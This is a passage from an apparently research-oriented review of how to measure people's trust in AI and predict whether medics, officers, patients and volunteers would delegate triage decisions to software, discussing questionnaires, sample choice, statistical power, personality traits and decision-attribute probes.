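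The second conclusion is reasonable, but the study can't show that trust has no effect. With 17 people, a simple correlation must reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant, so the study would probably have missed a relationship as strong as the one Kopka and colleagues found. The aviators also completed the checklist after each trial, so the researchers compared the ratings with what the aviators had already done. And the analysis used the checklist's total score, which Scharowski and colleagues advise against.

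### How well trust ratings predict behaviour

Larger collections of data suggest that people's trust ratings are related to their use of automation, but only weakly. Patton combined correlations from published experiments and found a weighted average of 0.15. Individual results ranged from −0.23 to 0.71, and the highest came from a study of six people. People who reported more trust also tended to check less, and this relationship was somewhat stronger, with an average correlation of −0.31 in studies that tracked eye movements.

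A correlation of 0.15 means that differences in trust account for about 2% of the differences in use. If 200 medics were divided into a more trusting half and a less trusting half, about 55 of the 100 more trusting medics would also be in the top half for use of the software, compared with 45 of the less trusting. Using trust to predict which half a medic falls in for use would therefore be right about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

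The two recent studies of AI advice are more encouraging, with correlations of 0.37 and 0.43. At 0.4, about 63 of the more trusting medics would be in the top half. But Kopka and colleagues measured trust after participants had decided whether to switch, and people may have adjusted their ratings to fit that decision. Both studies also concern taking advice rather than handing over authority. The aviator study is the closest evidence here on handing over authority, and it found no relationship.

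*Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports far higher correlations between trust and switching, from 0.80 to 0.95, but these are not comparable because the researchers grouped interactions by the user's level of trust and correlated the group averages. This removes most of the variation between individuals. The result shows that switching rises with trust on average, but predicting what one medic will do requires accounting for that individual variation.

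The relationship is weak partly because people compare the machine with themselves. In Patton's own experiments, people used automation more when their trust in it was high relative to their confidence in doing the task unaided. A surgeon may trust the software and still trust her own judgement more. A trust questionnaire should therefore include a question about self-confidence.

Trust ratings may be more useful for comparing machines than for comparing people. In *The relationship of trust and dependence*, Patton and Wickens (2024) looked separately at experiments that varied the automation's reliability. Greater reliability increased both trust and use, but trust ratings rose twice as fast as use. If medics rate one AI a point higher than another, they will probably use it more, but a researcher who assumes that use rises as much as trust will overestimate the difference in use.

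### When asking changes the answer

Asking people about an AI can affect what they do next. In *Intermediate Judgments and Trust in Artificial Intelligence-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), 192 participants played image analysts and saw 21 pictures that an AI had supposedly labelled. Half said whether they agreed with the AI, while the others only acknowledged its advice. After 5 to 35 seconds, everyone rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to delegate the decision to AI in future. The study counted a rating of 75 or more as delegation.

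The group that was asked the extra question delegated more often than the group that wasn't at six of the seven waiting times, by an average of 2.6 percentage points across all seven. The two groups should have delegated equally often if the question made no difference. With a five-second wait, the delegation rate was 46% with the extra question and 41% without it. At that wait, 71% of responses to the extra question agreed with the AI and 29% disagreed. Delegation followed 60% of the responses that agreed and 14% of those that disagreed.

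The study explains the gap with the mathematics of quantum theory, in which measuring a system changes its state. A simpler explanation is that people who have just agreed with an AI may want to stay consistent, which would raise the total because most people agreed. The effect is also small, and people only stated how likely they were to hand over a decision, without actually doing so.

Answering trust questions may not affect whether people follow an AI's recommendations. In *Questioning trust in AI research* (2026), Schrills, Franke and colleagues varied when 149 people answered trust questions and how many they answered. Neither made a detectable difference to how often people agreed with the AI's recommendations. Judging a specific answer may commit people in a way that general trust questions do not. Researchers can check for an effect by asking half the participants about trust before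 the delegation choice and half afterwards. If the two halves delegate at different rates, the questions probably influenced the choice.

### Testing whether trust is calibrated

Trust is calibrated if it rises and falls with how well the machine performs. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) points out that a single trust score can't show this, because high trust might be justified in one system and reckless in another. A test of calibration needs at least two levels of machine performance, or a record of when the machine was right.

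Suppose two medics, Ana and Ben, work through triage cases with agreed right answers. They use a strong version of the software, which is right in 18 of 20 cases, and a weak version, which is right in 12 of 20. To keep the sums simple, suppose both medics first choose a different answer from the weak version in all 20 cases and then decide whether to switch to its answer.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
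| Trust in the strong version (1 to 7) | 6 | 6 |
| Trust in the weak version (1 to 7) | 3 | 6 |
| Right recommendations followed, weak version | 9 of 12 (75%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| Wrong recommendations followed, weak version | 2 of 8 (25%) | 4 of 8 (50%) |
| Overall switch rate, weak version | 55% | 55% |

The switch rates are identical, but only Ana's trust is calibrated. Her trust drops by three points when the software gets worse, while Ben's stays the same. Ana is also three times as likely to follow a right recommendation as a wrong one, while Ben is almost equally likely to follow either. Ben shows more over-reliance (following wrong recommendations) and more under-reliance (rejecting right ones) than Ana.

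Ana's ratings don't show whether she trusts the software too much or too little, because a 3 on a seven-point scale doesn't correspond to a particular success rate. Researchers can instead ask her how many of the next 20 cases the software will get right. If she says 16 and it gets 12 right, she has overestimated it by four.

This method needs right answers, which difficult triage decisions don't have. Researchers can include some clear-cut cases and test calibration on those. That would show whether a medic notices when software misses a haemorrhage, but not whether she is right to let it choose between two patients when experts disagree about the choice.

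### Two minutes for trust questions

Participants in Scharowski and colleagues' study took an average of 11 minutes to answer about 80 questionnaire items and watch two videos, or roughly eight seconds an item. At that rate, two minutes is enough for about 15 items. The full checklist would take up most of those two minutes for a single decision-maker, and a delegation study usually has two or three.

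McGrath and colleagues cut the checklist down to three items for this kind of situation. The short form, called the S-TIAS, responds to changes in a system's trustworthiness and predicts intentions to rely on it much as the full version does. It gives a single score, so it can't separate distrust from a lack of trust. For a study with three decision-makers, a sensible set would be 15 items, five about each decision-maker. These would be the three S-TIAS items, one on whether the participant expects its decisions to cause harm, and one on how many of the next 20 clear-cut cases the participant expects it to get right. In a blinded study, the items should refer to "the decision-maker" instead of "the system", and the researchers should check that the reworded items still work.

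TAIGHA-S is the better choice when participants are patients or members of the public receiving health advice from an AI, because its four items cover both trust and distrust and its developers tested it in that situation. Researchers can send the propensity scale with the consent form, days before the session, and the software can record switching, checking and overrides without any extra questions for participants.

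## Choosing whose trust to measure: medics, hospital staff, patients and volunteers

Triage software needs the trust of several people before it can take over a queue. The medic hands it the decisions, a commander or hospital has to authorise the medic to do so, and the patients are affected by the result, usually without having had a say. Each of them risks something different by trusting the software. If it leaves a treatable patient until last, the patient may die, the medic has to live with having handed over the queue, and the hospital has to answer for every other case the software has handled.

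Trust measured in one group may therefore be a poor predictor of trust in another. A hospital could approve software that its medics refuse to use, and medics could accept software that their patients would strongly object to. Before recruiting participants, researchers need to decide whose trust they want to predict.

### Officers who would authorise the software

In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. The US military draws its generals and admirals from this group, so their role is closer to that of the commander who authorises an AI than that of the medic who uses one. Nearly 100 gave usable answers, according to Lushenko's earlier account for West Point's Modern War Institute. Each officer read descriptions of nine imaginary AI systems in a large war and rated their trust in each from 1 to 5.

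The descriptions varied nine attributes at random: the platform, purpose, precision and autonomy of the system, the civilian casualties it caused, the soldiers it saved, its contribution to the mission, how it was regulated, and which other country used it. Because the attributes varied independently, comparing average ratings shows how much each one matters. Researchers call this a conjoint experiment. The main effects, converted to points on the five-point scale, were:

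| Change in the system | Change in trust |
|---|---|
| Most civilian casualties instead of fewest | −1.2 |
| Maximum precision instead of moderate | +0.4 |
| Full autonomy instead of control shared with a human | −0.4 |
| International regulation instead of none | +0.4 |
| High contribution to the mission instead of medium | +0.2 |

Full autonomy reduced trust most when the AI carried out strikes. One officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." Trust did not detectably depend on whether the system worked on the ground, in the air or in space, or on whether China or France also had it.

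These results are about stated trust in weapons and intelligence systems. Lushenko did not include triage among the purposes varied, and the officers were a convenience sample. Still, the results suggest that someone who authorises triage software will care about things a medic might never ask about, such as who regulates it.

Even within the military, trust in AI depends on whom researchers survey. Lushenko repeated the survey with nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which prepares students to become officers. The cadets trusted AI more than the senior officers did. They were also more willing to accept inaccurate systems, especially ones that contributed a lot to the mission. A survey of cadets alone would have overestimated senior officers' trust.

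### Hospital staff

Hospital staff also differ in their views. Petrica, Marza and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in emergency department triage*, surveyed 151 medical and technical professionals and students, mostly by asking contacts in Romania to pass the questionnaire on. They used an algorithm to sort the respondents by their general attitudes to AI into a cautious group of 39, a pragmatic middle group of 77 and an enthusiastic group of 35.

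Profession poorly predicted which group someone belonged to. The cautious group, for example, had 20 medical respondents and 19 technical ones. The groups did differ in their views on triage. Six of the 20 cautious medical respondents said AI could play no role in emergency triage, compared with 2 of the other 62.

The survey is weak evidence for three distinct groups. This kind of algorithm produces as many groups as researchers specify, even when opinions vary smoothly, and here the groups overlapped considerably. The survey also provides little evidence about emergency staff, since only 24 of the 151 respondents had a background in emergency medicine and 61 were still undergraduates.

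People who dislike AI may ignore an invitation to a study about AI, and a sample without them will make delegation look more popular than it is. Researchers can reduce this problem by advertising the study as one about triage decisions and mentioning the AI later, provided participants can then withdraw.

Questionnaires also miss reasons for trust that the researchers didn't think to ask about. For *Influences on trust in the use of AI-based triage*, Steerling, Svedberg and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 professionals and 12 patients who had used the same AI in Swedish primary care. The AI questions patients in a chat and sends staff a report on their symptoms, possible diagnoses and urgency. Staff still make the decisions, so the interviews concern reliance rather than delegation.

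Both groups' trust depended partly on the patient, because the quality of the report depends on the patient's answers in the chat. Patients may not know what matters or may skip questions that seem irrelevant. One professional said it is easier to explain that your stomach hurts than that your mind hurts. Both groups also wanted the AI to follow a sensible medical logic and professionals to watch over patients' safety.

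The only difference between the groups was that the professionals alone judged the AI against knowledge from their own experience. This matters for the idea that people delegate to a machine that decides as they would, because an experienced nurse already has a way of doing triage for the machine to match. A patient may have strong views about fairness but has probably never had to decide which patients to treat first.

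The interviews probably missed the people with the least trust, because anyone who had refused to use the AI could not have taken part. Managers supplied the names of staff who had used it, and the researchers invited patients through the AI after their cases had closed.

### Patients and the public

Researchers can reach patients in far larger numbers. In *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026) asked 3,000 US adults to imagine seeking help for a rash that an AI would diagnose from a photograph. Respondents saw six pairs of visits, chose the visit they preferred in each pair, and rated their trust in both diagnoses. This gives 36,000 observations, but from only 3,000 people.

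The AI's performance mattered most. Compared with a visit whose AI was worse than a general practitioner, respondents were 19 percentage points more likely to choose one whose AI equalled a general practitioner and 33 points more likely to choose one whose AI was better than a specialist. A clinician's presence added 18 points, and approval by the US regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), added 11. Trust ratings followed nearly the same pattern.

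Regulation may matter more in other situations. In *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care* (2026), regulatory approval raised people's odds of intending to use an AI device by 73%, and high performance raised them by 59%.

The rash experiment made respondents choose between two visits that both involved AI, so it doesn't show how many would accept medical AI at all. The preference for a clinician is a problem for plans to take humans off the loop, because patients value a clinician's involvement about as much as a competent AI, and they lose it when the medic delegates and leaves.

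Chen, Wang and Qiu (2026), in *Who is more trustworthy?*, compared trust in AI and human triage doctors in four online experiments with 976 people. In the first, participants looked at screenshots of a consultation about persistent headaches. The conversation was the same for everyone, but some saw a photograph of a named human doctor and others saw a robot. Average trust was 6.09 out of 7 for the human and 5.04 for the AI.

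The gap between trust in the human and trust in the AI was smaller among people with favourable attitudes to AI (6.19 and 5.72) than among the rest (4.76 and 3.30). This is partly to be expected, because the attitude questionnaire measured whether people considered AI reliable and safe, which is close to measuring whether they trust it.

How close participants felt to an AI doctor also depended on the illness. For a sore throat and a cough, they felt as close to an AI with a human face as to a human doctor, but when the symptoms suggested HIV, they felt much closer to the human. Chen and colleagues measured closeness here rather than trust, but their other experiments linked the two.

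A patient's trust in the medic can also change once an AI is involved. In *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies* (Madanay, 2025), 1,606 US adults imagined getting lung scan results. When the radiologist recommended less testing than the AI did, only 48% chose to follow the radiologist, compared with about 63% when the two agreed. There was no such drop overall when the radiologist recommended more testing than the AI did, although people who generally prefer to avoid treatment disliked that recommendation.

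A triage medic who gives a patient a lower priority than the software did might face the same reaction. Medics who expect that reaction may be reluctant to overrule the software, and an observer could mistake their reluctance for trust.

None of these patients had to compete with others for care. Someone might let an AI diagnose a rash but object when it puts another patient ahead of them, so a study of patients' trust in triage needs to include situations where care is scarce.

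### Can volunteers stand in for medics?

Researchers sometimes ask members of the public to imagine being the decision-maker instead of the patient. Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many people want an AI that reasons as they do, and support this with a survey of 150 US volunteers recruited online. Part of the survey was about AI that decides which patient gets a donated kidney.

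Most of the volunteers considered accuracy essential. More than a quarter also considered it essential that the AI decide as they would with enough time and information, and another quarter found this very desirable. When they ranked six equally accurate kinds of AI, they put two that reasoned like them at the top. Of two equally understandable AIs, they preferred the one that reasoned like them, even though they could modify only the other.

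This supports the matching hypothesis, but only as a stated preference among people with no particular experience of allocating organs, who were imagining how they would decide. A transplant physician knows the allocation rules, has seen their consequences, and is accountable for the outcome, and any of these might make the physician care more or less about a match. The survey's wording may also have contributed to this result, since it initially described the alternative as a reasoning process that "can feel unfamiliar or foreign".

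Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, test more directly whether civilians can stand in for the military. They gave 236 West Point cadets a task that 702 members of the public had already done. The members of the public were also aged 25 or under and had some university education. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then usually received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer.

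In the easier rounds with AI advice, the public switched to a wrong answer on that advice 9.0% of the time, and the cadets did so 3.9% of the time. The cadets also changed their answers more often when their adviser was well tested (8.5% of rounds) than when it was still in testing (4.6%). The public's rates were nearly the same, at 11.7% and 11.4%.

Both groups seemed equally likely to reject correct advice, but this comparison is weak. The number of rounds in the analysis is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, so the analysis probably includes many rounds in which people already agreed with the AI and had nothing to change.

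A questionnaire would not have shown the difference, because the cadets and the public had similar average trust in AI (0.61 and 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1).

Military training may not explain why the cadets and the public differed in following wrong advice. The public participants came from nine countries and took part in 2022, while the cadets took part in 2025. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77% of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52%, barely better than guessing. The difference in following wrong advice remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but results from people who can barely do a task may not reliably predict how experts will treat a machine that does it for them.

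Volunteers are easier to recruit in large numbers. Bracic and colleagues surveyed 3,000 people in three weeks, while Petrica and colleagues took about nine months to find 24 with a background in emergency medicine. A lay sample is the right choice for questions about patients or the public, and it is good enough for checking whether people misread a scenario or whether questionnaire items measure the same thing.

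Volunteers can't show how often medics will delegate, or how good the software must be before they do, because both depend on expertise, training and responsibility. Finding that a match matters to volunteers would be a reason to test medics, but not a substitute for testing them. If researchers can't recruit military medics, paramedics and emergency nurses are a much better second choice than the general public.

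### Sixty medics or 600 volunteers

Suppose a team has $12,000 to spend on participants. A medic costs $200 and a volunteer costs $20, so the team can afford 60 medics or 600 volunteers. The table shows the smallest effect that each sample would have an 80% chance of detecting, at the usual 5% significance level.

| What the team wants to detect | 60 medics | 600 volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| A preference for the matched AI, one choice each (50% means no preference) | 69% | 56% |
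| The same preference, twelve choices each | 61% | 53% |
| A difference between two equal groups, if half of one group delegates | 33 points | 11 points |
| A correlation between a trait and delegation | 0.35 | 0.11 |

The twelve-choice figures assume that one person's choices correlate at 0.3. With that correlation, the 720 choices made by sixty medics (twelve each) provide as much information as about 167 independent choices.

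DARPA's targets illustrate this. If medics preferred the aligned AI 85% of the time, a study of 60 medics making one choice each would almost certainly detect the preference. If they preferred it 60% of the time, the same study would have only about a one-in-four chance of detecting any preference. Having each medic make twelve choices would raise that chance to about three in four.

Extra choices help much less with traits, because each medic still has only one score for a trait such as preference for control. If a trait predicts delegation as weakly as trust ratings predict the use of automation (a correlation of 0.15), a study of 60 medics would have about a 20% chance of detecting the link, while a study of 600 volunteers would have about a 95% chance.

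But the larger sample can produce a precise estimate for the wrong group. Suppose 70% of medics prefer the matched AI but only 58% of the public do. A typical study of 600 volunteers would put the figure between 54% and 62%, and a reader who applied that range to medics would underestimate their preference. A typical study of 60 medics would give a wider range, between 58% and 82%, but it would include the correct figure.

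Splitting the money equally between the two groups doesn't solve the problem. With 30 medics and 300 volunteers, the team could reliably detect only differences of about 27 points or more, so it could not show that volunteers are a fair substitute for medics.

To test whether a match affects medics' delegation, the team should recruit the 60 medics and have each make many choices. To search a long list of traits for weak predictors, it should start with volunteers and then test only the few promising traits on medics. The In the Moment researchers also ran their pilot on civilians before they studied military medical staff.

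## Measuring general traits that may predict delegation

Researchers need to measure medics' general traits as well as how closely each AI matches each medic. Otherwise, in a study that gives each medic only one AI, researchers could mistake an easy-going medic for one who is well matched to the AI.

The main candidates are:

| Trait | Typical instrument | Expected effect on delegation to AI |
|---|---|---|
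| Propensity to trust machines | Propensity-to-trust scale | More |
| Favourable attitude to AI | General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale | More |
| Experience with AI | Questions about how often people use it and for what | Unclear, since regular users know both its strengths and its mistakes |
| Personality | Big Five Inventory | More for open people, less for neurotic ones |
| Desire for control | Desirability of Control Scale | Less |
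| Confidence in one's own skill | Rating of one's own ability at the task | Less |
| Risk aversion | Domain-Specific Risk-Taking Scale, or choices between gambles | Depends on whether the AI or one's own judgement seems riskier |
| Maximising (seeking the best option instead of a good-enough one) | Maximization Inventory | Unclear, since maximisers find decisions harder but may not settle for the AI's answer |
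| Habitual decision style | Melbourne Decision Making Questionnaire | More for people who usually leave decisions to others |

### Attitudes, personality and control

Propensity to trust machines is the obvious predictor, but the evidence for it comes mostly from other questionnaires, and it didn't detectably predict delegation among the army aviators.

Attitudes have the same problem. In their 35-country survey, Yankouskaya and colleagues found that trust in online information was the strongest predictor of willingness to give an AI each of four roles: companion, mental-health adviser, teacher and doctor. Optimism and life satisfaction were weaker predictors. Women were less willing than men to give an AI each role, especially those of doctor and teacher. But the same questionnaire measured both the predictors and the outcomes.

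Personality researchers usually measure five broad traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. *Passing the Buck to AI* (Mei, Pang and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier findings on these traits. Conscientious people placed more trust in some AI systems that make recommendations. Among students in India and Thailand, those who scored high on openness were more likely to use ChatGPT, while agreeable and neurotic students were less likely to. These findings are about trusting a recommender or using a chatbot, and a medic could do both without letting software decide which patients are treated first.

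Desire for control is more closely related to delegation, but it is easy to confuse with dislike of AI. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf ran two laboratory experiments, one on hiring and one on forecasting, to separate the two. With real incentives, the same participants stated how willing they were to delegate to an AI and, separately, to a human. Someone who refuses both probably dislikes giving up control, while someone who refuses only the AI objects to AI specifically. The Karlsruhe experiments can't be used to make this distinction for any individual, because no participant had both options.

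There is less evidence on risk. Smith and colleagues, for example, report no data on how loss aversion or overconfidence relates to delegating decisions to an AI.

### Passing the buck to AI

Mei and colleagues tested habitual decision style on 810 volunteers from 69 countries. They used the Melbourne Decision Making Questionnaire, which is based on Irving Janis and Leon Mann's theory of how people cope with the stress of deciding. The questionnaire distinguishes four patterns. Vigilant people search carefully before choosing, hypervigilant people decide in an anxious rush, buckpassers leave decisions to others, and procrastinators put them off. Mei and colleagues left out procrastination because testing it could have required unlimited time.

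The buckpassing scale has six statements, such as "I prefer to leave decisions to others". Each scores 0, 1 or 2 depending on how true it is for the person, so the total runs from 0 to 12.

Participants imagined preparing a leaflet for a children's health organisation and judged whether ten statements about nutrition were facts or myths. For each one, they could answer unaided or ask to see ChatGPT's decision and then its explanation. The researchers warned them that the AI might be wrong, and it was wrong about four of the ten statements.

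On average, participants asked for the AI's decision 30% of the time. The researchers had registered nine predictions in advance, one for each combination of pattern and outcome below, and four of them held:

| Outcome | Buckpassing | Vigilance | Hypervigilance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for the AI's decision | Odds up 6% per point | No detectable effect | No detectable effect |
| Time spent on its explanation | 0.40 seconds less per point | 0.53 seconds more per point | No detectable effect |
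| Self-rated reliance on the AI | Odds of a higher rating up 9% per point | No detectable effect | No detectable effect |

People with high buckpassing scores (more than one standard deviation above the mean) asked for the AI's decision 33% of the time, compared with 25% for people with low scores. Of the high scorers, 20% said they had relied on the AI most or all of the time, as did 12% of low scorers. The differences in reading time were also small. Participants one standard deviation above the mean on buckpassing spent about 2.4 seconds less on an explanation than those one standard deviation below the mean, and the average was 14 seconds.

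These effects are real but weak. The three decision patterns together explained only 0.6% of the variation in whether people asked for the AI's decision. Differences that the questionnaire didn't capture, both between participants and between statements, explained another 46%.

Confidence in one's own knowledge was a better predictor of asking for the AI's decision than buckpassing was. People who rated their nutrition knowledge as average had 81% higher odds of asking than people who rated theirs above average. In the same analysis, people one standard deviation above the mean on buckpassing had about 34% higher odds than people one standard deviation below it. This fits Patton's finding that people weigh their trust in a machine against their confidence in themselves. A single question asking people to rate their skill at triage may therefore predict delegation better than a questionnaire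 about how they usually make decisions.

The study measured reliance rather than delegation. One option, a button marked "Use the AI decision", was close to delegation, but participants hardly ever pressed it. Mei and colleagues suspect that the layout was confusing or that people wanted to make the final decision themselves. Participants who looked at the AI's answer usually entered the same one themselves, agreeing with it on 83% of the statements for which they had seen it.

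When the AI was wrong, participants who had looked at its decision were right only 23% of the time, compared with 57% for those who hadn't. Even so, high buckpassers were not detectably less accurate overall, so the study doesn't show that they trust AI too much.

### LUCIFER and choices between bad options

Mistaking a food myth for a fact has mild consequences. Neil Shortland and colleagues developed the Least-worst Uncertain Choice Inventory for Emergency Responses (LUCIFER) to study decisions more like those in triage. It measures how people differ in making decisions when every option could do harm, as when a soldier must decide what to do about a civilian who may be hostile. Its scenarios come from interviews with soldiers, police officers and emergency workers. According to *The Effect of a 3-Minute Mindfulness Intervention*, over 1,000 practitioners in the United States and Britain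 have taken it. Shortland has since worked with DARPA to apply it to emergency triage.

A scenario works like this:

1. The participant hears a recording, with background noise, that describes an emergency, and says when they are ready to decide.
2. They choose between an "approach" option, which tries to improve the situation, and an "avoidance" option, which holds back to prevent further harm.
3. They submit their choice. The software records how long they took to choose and how long they then hesitated before committing.
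4. A second recording either tests their commitment to that choice or moves the story on, and they choose again.
5. They rate their confidence and how difficult they found the decisions.

LUCIFER doesn't include an option to delegate. It could still help predict delegation, because people who find a choice hard may be more likely to delegate it, as they were in the Karlsruhe study.

Maximisers are an obvious group to test because they want the best option and LUCIFER offers only bad ones. Shortland, Alison and Thompson (2020) gave LUCIFER to 287 military personnel in *Military maximizers*. The maximisers found the decisions harder and took longer to make them.

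Shortland, Thompson and Alison (2020), in *Police Perfection*, repeated the test with 96 senior British police officers. On average, the officers took 22 seconds to say they were ready and 14 seconds to decide. Maximisers again found the decisions harder (a correlation of 0.25), but they were no slower and no more likely to choose avoidance. The researchers suggest that police training may override the urge to keep looking for alternatives.

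Scores on the Maximization Inventory are linked with difficulty partly because the inventory also asks about difficulty. Twelve of its 34 items ask how hard people find decisions, for example whether they usually worry about making a wrong one. People who say they find decisions difficult in general are likely to say the same about the ten they have just made.

In *Avoidant authority*, Shortland, McCusker and colleagues (2023) gave 234 US Army soldiers a longer version with eight scenarios and 16 decisions. In each scenario, the soldier had to decide as either a company commander or the more senior battalion commander. Soldiers found decisions slightly harder in the senior role. In the military scenarios, they were also a little more likely to choose avoidance when they felt more powerful. Someone's role can therefore change how they decide, and a medic's scores from a training course may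 not apply when she is in charge of a real emergency.

### One decision or many

A single decision depends on the medic's traits, but also on the patients, the options, what the medic has just seen, and luck. Over many decisions, these other influences tend to cancel out, so the effect of the medic's stable traits becomes clearer. Psychologists call this the principle of aggregation, and it explains why a broad trait may barely predict a single decision but predict a person's average over many decisions much better.

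The soldiers' results show how much averaging can help. Stable differences between soldiers accounted for about 12% of the variation in how long a decision took, but for at most 0.4% of the variation in whether they chose approach or avoidance. Suppose a questionnaire correlates at 0.5 with a person's long-run tendency, which would be very good. If *p* is the share of variation due to the person, the questionnaire's correlation with the average of *k* decisions is

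0.5 × √(*kp* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*p*)).

For the time taken over 16 decisions, *kp* is 1.92 and the bottom of the fraction is 2.8, which gives a correlation of 0.41. The table shows other cases:

| Decisions averaged | Correlation with time taken | Correlation with approach or avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| 16 | 0.41 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 0.48 | 0.27 |

Averaging across scenarios works well for soldiers' speed, because some are consistently slower than others. It is much less useful for their choices, because a soldier who held back in one scenario was hardly more likely than anyone else to hold back in the next. The soldiers' totals out of 16 had a standard deviation of 1.88, and chance alone could have produced one of up to about 2.0 even if they all had the same tendency to hold back. In these scenarios, there was therefore almost no consistent difference between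 soldiers in holding back that a questionnaire could predict. This is a reason to measure narrower attributes with triage scenarios instead.

In Mei and colleagues' experiment, some people were clearly more likely than others to ask the AI for its decision, at least over the few minutes the experiment lasted. The share of statements for which people asked had a standard deviation of 26 percentage points. If everyone had been equally likely to ask, chance alone would have produced a standard deviation of about 14 points.

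The gap between high and low scorers on buckpassing implies a correlation of about 0.1 with how often people turned to the AI, even though each person's rate was averaged over ten decisions. Adding more statements to the buckpassing questionnaire would not raise the correlation much. Researchers would do better to find a trait more closely related to delegation, or to record how often people turn to the AI in practice cases.

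### How trait studies go wrong

People's descriptions of themselves may not match what they do. Shortland and colleagues also gave the 234 soldiers a questionnaire on their general habit of avoiding decisions. Scores correlated at −0.034 with the soldiers' choices in LUCIFER, which is unsurprising because those choices showed almost no stable tendency. But scores also correlated at only 0.003 with the time the soldiers took, which did differ consistently from one soldier to another. Researchers can detect this mismatch only if they record behaviour as well as answers. If a trait predicts how people rate a task but not what they do in it, as maximising did among the police, the questionnaires may be measuring little more than how people see themselves.

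A trait can also predict delegation because it is correlated with something else, such as age or experience with AI. Younger people in Mei and colleagues' study scored higher on buckpassing and also asked for the AI's decision more often. After the researchers adjusted for age, education, nutrition knowledge and belief in AI's accuracy, the effect of buckpassing on asking fell by about a quarter and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.06). They didn't adjust for how much people had used AI. Doing so might have reduced the effect further.

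A trait that stands in for the real cause of delegation can still be a useful predictor, but only while the two remain linked. Suppose open-minded medics delegate more only because they have already tried the software at home. Openness would then stop predicting delegation soon after the hospital trained everyone to use the software. To check for this, researchers should ask about AI use and test whether the trait still predicts delegation among people with similar experience.

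Testing many traits on few people is perhaps the easiest mistake to make, because each extra questionnaire takes only a few minutes. In the police study, for example, Shortland and colleagues split the 96 officers into 56 with only police experience and 40 who had also served in the military. Maximising was linked to how difficult the decisions felt but not to the options chosen among the 56, and to the options chosen but not to difficulty among the 40. The difference could be real, but the study's regression tables contain 113 estimated effects, and about six of those would look significant by chance if no trait had any effect.

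The problem would be worse in a study that searched for traits. If researchers tested 20 unrelated traits on 60 medics, and none truly predicted delegation, they would still have a 64% chance of finding at least one that seemed to. With so few people, a correlation has to reach about 0.25 to count as significant, so the false link would also look more than twice as strong as the one between buckpassing and asking for the AI's decision. Researchers can guard against this by naming a few traits in advance, reporting the ones that fail (as Mei and colleagues did), and testing any unexpected link on new people before believing it.

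## Profiling how a person makes triage decisions

General traits predict individual choices poorly, so researchers also use triage cases to measure narrower decision-making attributes. A decision profile is a person's measured values on one or more of these attributes.

### Finding candidates

Researchers usually start by interviewing experts. MITRE's *Cognitive Engineering Toolkit* (2021), a handbook from a non-profit that does research for the US government, suggests two interview methods, the Critical Decision Method and Applied Cognitive Task Analysis. In the first, an expert recalls a hard case and the interviewer goes through it several times, looking for moments when the expert could have acted differently and asking what would have changed their mind. If a medic says she left a patient because she heard shouting from the next building, searching for more casualties is a candidate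 attribute.

Hu and colleagues used interviews of this general kind. DARPA's contractor Soar Technology (SoarTech) relied at first on a single adviser, a former army colonel and NATO surgeon who had helped write the army's doctrine on combat casualties. Phillips, Tanaka and Woods, in *An Approach for Visualizing Comparison of Human and AI Decision-Making*, list the five resulting candidates: willingness to deny or withdraw care, willingness to depart from policy, and the priority a medic gives to quality of life, to the mission, and to some patients' lives over others. Another adviser might have produced a different list, and Phillips and colleagues say any replication should start from a sound theory of decision-making.

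### Defining an attribute

The definition of an attribute has to describe both ends of the scale, and a competent medic must be able to fall at either end. Stopping a haemorrhage quickly is a skill rather than an attribute, because nobody would defend doing it slowly. The table gives the main attributes that researchers have since measured in medics. The first two definitions come from *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* (Cohn, Bixler and colleagues, 2025), and the other four come from McVay and colleagues.

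| Attribute | A high scorer | A low scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Number of lives saved | Treats several moderately injured patients before one critical patient, if more will survive | Treats the most severely injured patient first, even if fewer survive |
| Quality of life | Favours patients likely to recover good function | May favour severely impaired patients, even if their quality of life will probably stay limited |
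| Merit | Favours patients who bear no moral responsibility for the situation | Ignores who was responsible |
| Affiliation | Favours patients close to the medic's own unit | Ignores which unit patients belong to |
| Personal safety | Puts their own safety first when triage is dangerous | Accepts danger to reach patients |
| Search or stay | Leaves current patients to look for more casualties | Stays with current patients |

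Cohn and colleagues call the first attribute both "Volume of Life" and "Value of Life", and Dstl calls it quantity of life. A low score on this attribute means that a medic gives more weight to the patient in the worst condition, not that she cares little about deaths.

This list has changed a good deal. Cohn and colleagues report on only three of SoarTech's five candidates: denying care, quality of life and the mission. The team then tried maximising, orthodoxy and "sacred values" (values that people refuse to trade away) in a small internal test. It later settled on lives saved and quality of life, because these stood out most in triage decisions. Cohn and colleagues don't say what, if anything, was wrong with the others.

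In their study of 64 military medical staff, McVay and colleagues measured four of the six attributes in the table, leaving out lives saved and quality of life. Researchers still use those two, and Dstl measured both in October 2025, along with merit and affiliation. Some of the newer attributes resemble older ones. Merit is similar to "moral desert" in the 2024 dataset, and search or stay is roughly the reverse of that dataset's "continuing care".

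### Writing a probe

A probe is a short scenario with fixed options that tests one attribute. The patients should differ in the feature being tested and in as little else as possible, and both answers should be defensible. An invented probe for merit might read:

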